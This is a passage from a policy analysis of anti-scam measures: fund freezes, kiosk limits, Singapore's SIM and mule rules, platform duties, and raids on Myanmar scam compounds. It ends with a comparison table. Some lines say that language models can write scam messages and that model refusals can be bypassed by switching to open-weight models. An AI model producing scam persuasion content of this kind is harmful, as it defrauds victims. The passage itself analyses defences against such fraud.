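
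### Recovering money and capping kiosks

After a victim has sent money, the FBI can ask banks to freeze it. In 2024, it did this for 3,020 complaints involving about $848 million, and banks froze $562 million, or 66%. A company that has just paid a false invoice often finds out within days, which is soon enough for a freeze, but A.H. learned that her investment was fake long after the money had gone.

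Singapore's figures show how much harder cryptocurrency is to recover than ordinary money. In the first half of 2026, the police froze S$8 million in cryptocurrency, about 12% of the cryptocurrency victims had sent directly to scammers, and S$89.7 million in ordinary money, about 26% of the remaining losses. These percentages are approximate because some of the frozen funds may have come from earlier frauds.

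About 70% of the cryptocurrency that victims in Singapore lost was Tether. The issuer can freeze the coins only if it learns of the address before launderers move them, and launderers often need only minutes to do so.

Limits on cryptocurrency kiosks force victims to pay more slowly. California has capped transactions at $1,000 per customer per day since 2024. The average loss in American complaints involving a kiosk was about $28,900 in 2025, which would take 29 days to pay under that limit. A victim without an exchange account might give up on paying or tell somebody, but one with an account can send the whole sum from home, so a cap on its own probably moves some of the largest losses to other channels.

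Police in Singapore report a similar shift, with victims increasingly depositing cash at ATMs or handing over cash, gold, luxury watches and bank cards in person. This keeps the fraud going but costs scam groups more, because they need couriers in Singapore, where the police can catch them. Since 30 December 2025, people who launder scam proceeds there have faced up to 12 strokes of the cane. The police and the Ministry of Law have responded to the shift by training staff at banks and precious-metal dealers to spot victims.

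Losses in Singapore to scammers posing as officials fell 32% in the first half of 2026, to S$90.8 million. The country changed so many rules in a short time that nobody can say which of them caused the drop.

### Phone lines, profiles and advertisements

Singapore also limits the accounts that scammers use. Since October 2025, the police have been able to bar known mules from services such as new bank accounts and phone lines. By the end of June 2026, they had restricted 1,423 people who supplied bank accounts and 1,439 who supplied phone lines. In February 2026, phone companies capped each customer at 10 postpaid SIM cards. Government agencies send their texts under a single registered name, and scammers have not managed to send texts under that name.

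Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Scams that began on online shopping sites rose by 2%, and those on Carousell, a local marketplace, rose by 17%. The police disconnected 19% fewer phone lines but took down 72% more websites and 46% more online accounts and advertisements. They interpret these changes as scammers moving online, though part of the rise in website takedowns reflects the police's better tools for finding them.

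One budget brand, eight Telecom, accounted for 11,032 (23%) of the roughly 47,500 lines the police cut off. This resembles the concentration Levchenko and colleagues found among spammers' banks, but a SIM card is much easier to replace than a merchant account. The police have gone after the shops that sold the cards, which at least affects every group that bought there.

Singapore's scam losses fell from about S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913 million in 2025, and by another 18% in the first half of 2026. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, romance scam cases fell from 428 to 373, and losses from S$12.2 million to S$8.4 million. Investment scam cases fell by 16%, but losses fell by only 5% because the average loss rose from about S$66,500 to S$75,300. Perhaps the rules stop poorer or more hesitant victims first, while those prepared to move large sums find a way round them.

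Dating sites and social networks can require new users to record a short video of their face, which software compares with the profile photographs. For the crew of three described earlier, which broke even at about $29 per account, a check that raised the price of a usable account to $40 would end the business. A compound whose victims pay $22,000 each could absorb the increase. Either could instead try to beat the check. The fraud-detection company BioCatch, which sells software to stop criminals from feeding fake video into identity checks, warns in UK Finance's report that they do this when opening accounts.

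Scammers can avoid sending first messages by advertising. Singapore's police describe ads that offer free investment tips and lead to WhatsApp groups, where scammers pose as both expert mentors and grateful students. A language model could easily write the students' messages.

When British banks shared intelligence with a large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent ads. A code that Singapore issued on 17 August 2026 requires major platforms to confirm that anyone advertising financial services has a license. The code is too recent to have results. Scams that began on Facebook fell 36% in the first half of the year, before the code was issued.

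### Who has to act

Singapore can order individual companies to act, and has sent such orders to Apple, Google and Meta over impersonation scams. The government has proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for companies that ignore these orders or its codes, a small sum for firms of that size. Britain puts the cost of scams on banks, while its communications regulator, Ofcom, is still consulting on stricter fraud duties for online platforms.

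The European Union's Digital Services Act makes marketplaces check who their sellers are and allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. An Australian law passed in February 2025 allows fines of around A$50 million for banks, phone companies and platforms that do too little against scams. U.S. officials mostly ask companies for help, and the Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force seeks partnerships with them.

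British banks object that they are the only businesses that have to refund victims, even though 66% of cases in 2025 began online and another 17% by phone or text. They want technology and phone companies to contribute money and marketplaces to verify sellers. But Business Quarter attributes only about a third of losses to online platforms, less than their share of cases, and about another third to phone networks. Banks also see the payment, which platforms rarely do.

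Internet companies have a stronger objection. Cogent, Oracle, AT&T and DigitalOcean, which carried some of the traffic from Myanmar's scam compounds, told AP that their networks are designed so that they can't see what passes over them, and that they act on valid reports of abuse. A duty to respond quickly to reports would avoid the loss of privacy that a duty to inspect traffic would impose on every customer.

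The refund rule offers some evidence that companies need a financial reason to act. Britain began publishing each big bank's fraud record in October 2023, a year before the refunds started. Frontier found little sign that publicity changed what banks did, but found that liability did. By the end of 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data on the platforms that fraudsters use. The banks' experience suggests that this will have a limited effect unless penalties follow.

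Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, told AP that helping scammers currently costs American companies nothing. Some companies do respond to exposure. UpCloud, a Finnish company, reviewed its risk checks after AP found the traffic and asked about it.

Singapore's data don't show whether its duties on platforms worked. Scams on the platforms under those duties fell by 14.1% in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as scams overall (14.4%).

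### Raids, seizures and internet cut-offs

Myanmar's authorities cracked down on compounds along the Thai border in autumn 2025, and the satellite internet company Starlink said it had cut off 2,500 of its kits near scam sites. By summer 2026, satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds deep inside the country, according to the Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). Devices at 13 or more of these compounds had used Starlink internet addresses between early March and the end of May 2026. The count of 13 is a minimum because it comes from a sample of devices.

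Cutting off a compound's internet is attractive because a single company can do it without soldiers. But Starlink is Myanmar's largest internet provider, so it can't cut service to the whole country without hurting ordinary users. The groups can also move their kits or buy new ones. At a hypothetical $500 each, replacing all 2,500 kits would cost $1.25 million. The groups probably lost more money from interrupted conversations than from losing equipment.

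Seizures can take much more. In October 2025, the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and US prosecutors moved to confiscate about $15 billion in Bitcoin that they linked to its chairman. The company denies wrongdoing. The $15 billion is more than half of what Griffin and Mei estimate flows through the industry in a year. But a seizure like this takes an owner's savings, and a compound can keep running with only enough cash to cover the next month's costs.

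Freezing many small accounts takes money from fraud groups and can also force them to buy new accounts. Police from ten countries and territories, including Singapore, Thailand and Canada, froze over 101,000 bank accounts in one operation in 2026 and seized about S$207 million, or about S$2,000 per account. Replacing them all at $500 each, the price used in the earlier examples, would cost about $50 million, but groups would spend less if they had already finished with many of them. Closing a marketplace where launderers advertise costs them far less, because they can move elsewhere, as Huione's vendors did.

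Gressel and colleagues predict that pressure on compounds will push groups toward automation. The cost of raids alone seems too small to cause this. If a raid costs a company of 300 people $500,000 and happens every two years, it adds about $70 a month per worker, compared with $1,200 a month for an expensive worker. The larger benefit of automation is that software needs no housing. A group that has cut its staff from 300 to 65 could work from ordinary offices or apartments, which police would find much harder to spot from the air than a compound.

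The 25 new sites suggest that this had not happened on a large scale by spring 2026. A company that expected to dismiss most of its workers soon would have little reason to build compounds, unless it was using them for something else. So far, raids seem to have led the industry to relocate more than to automate.

The move may make things worse for trafficked workers, because a compound far from the Thai border is harder to escape from and harder for aid groups to reach. Workers are still at risk after they are released. After Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet connections to Myanmar's border towns in February 2025, local militias freed about 7,000 people, many of whom then waited for weeks in crowded camps to go home. Governments rarely recognize survivors as trafficking victims, as the figures from Laos showed. Those without that status may face prosecution, or return home with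 debts that make another recruiter's offer tempting.

If groups automate, traffickers will need to recruit fewer workers, but the groups may sell the people they already hold or demand ransoms for them. Governments could plan for this by agreeing before a raid on who will house the workers and check whether they were trafficked.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Constraint it targets | Evidence of effect | Does cheaper conversation weaken it? |
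|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory refunds | Accounts that receive money | UK losses about 21% lower in the first year; some fraud moved abroad | Little, though small frauds outside the rule may grow |
| Payee-name checks | Posing as a known payee | UK impersonation losses at record lows, romance losses at a record high | No, but romance fraud already avoids them |
| Transfer delays | Time before the victim checks | One firm's losses half of its forecast | Yes, software can reassure a victim for weeks |
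| Blocking a victim's accounts | Access to her savings | 18 orders in a year; two of the first 12 reached the time limit | Yes, waiting six months costs about $4 |
| Recalls and freezes | Time to cash out | Singapore froze about 26% of ordinary money and 12% of cryptocurrency | No |
| Kiosk limits | Size and speed of payments | No clear before-and-after figures | Somewhat, for the same reason as delays |
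| SIM limits and mule restrictions | Phone lines and bank accounts | Scams by phone call in Singapore down 49%; more on a local marketplace | No, accounts matter more when conversation is cheap |
| Profile and advertiser checks | Accounts and contacts | 30% more fraudulent ads detected in a UK trial | No, but face swaps may defeat some checks |
| Raids and internet cut-offs | Housing and connecting workers | At least 25 new sites within months | Yes, a smaller staff is easier to hide |
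| Sanctions and seizures | Owners' profits | About $15 billion in one case; effect on the number of victims unknown | No |
| Model refusals and bans | Conversation | Groups can switch models | Yes, cheap open-weight models are the replacement |
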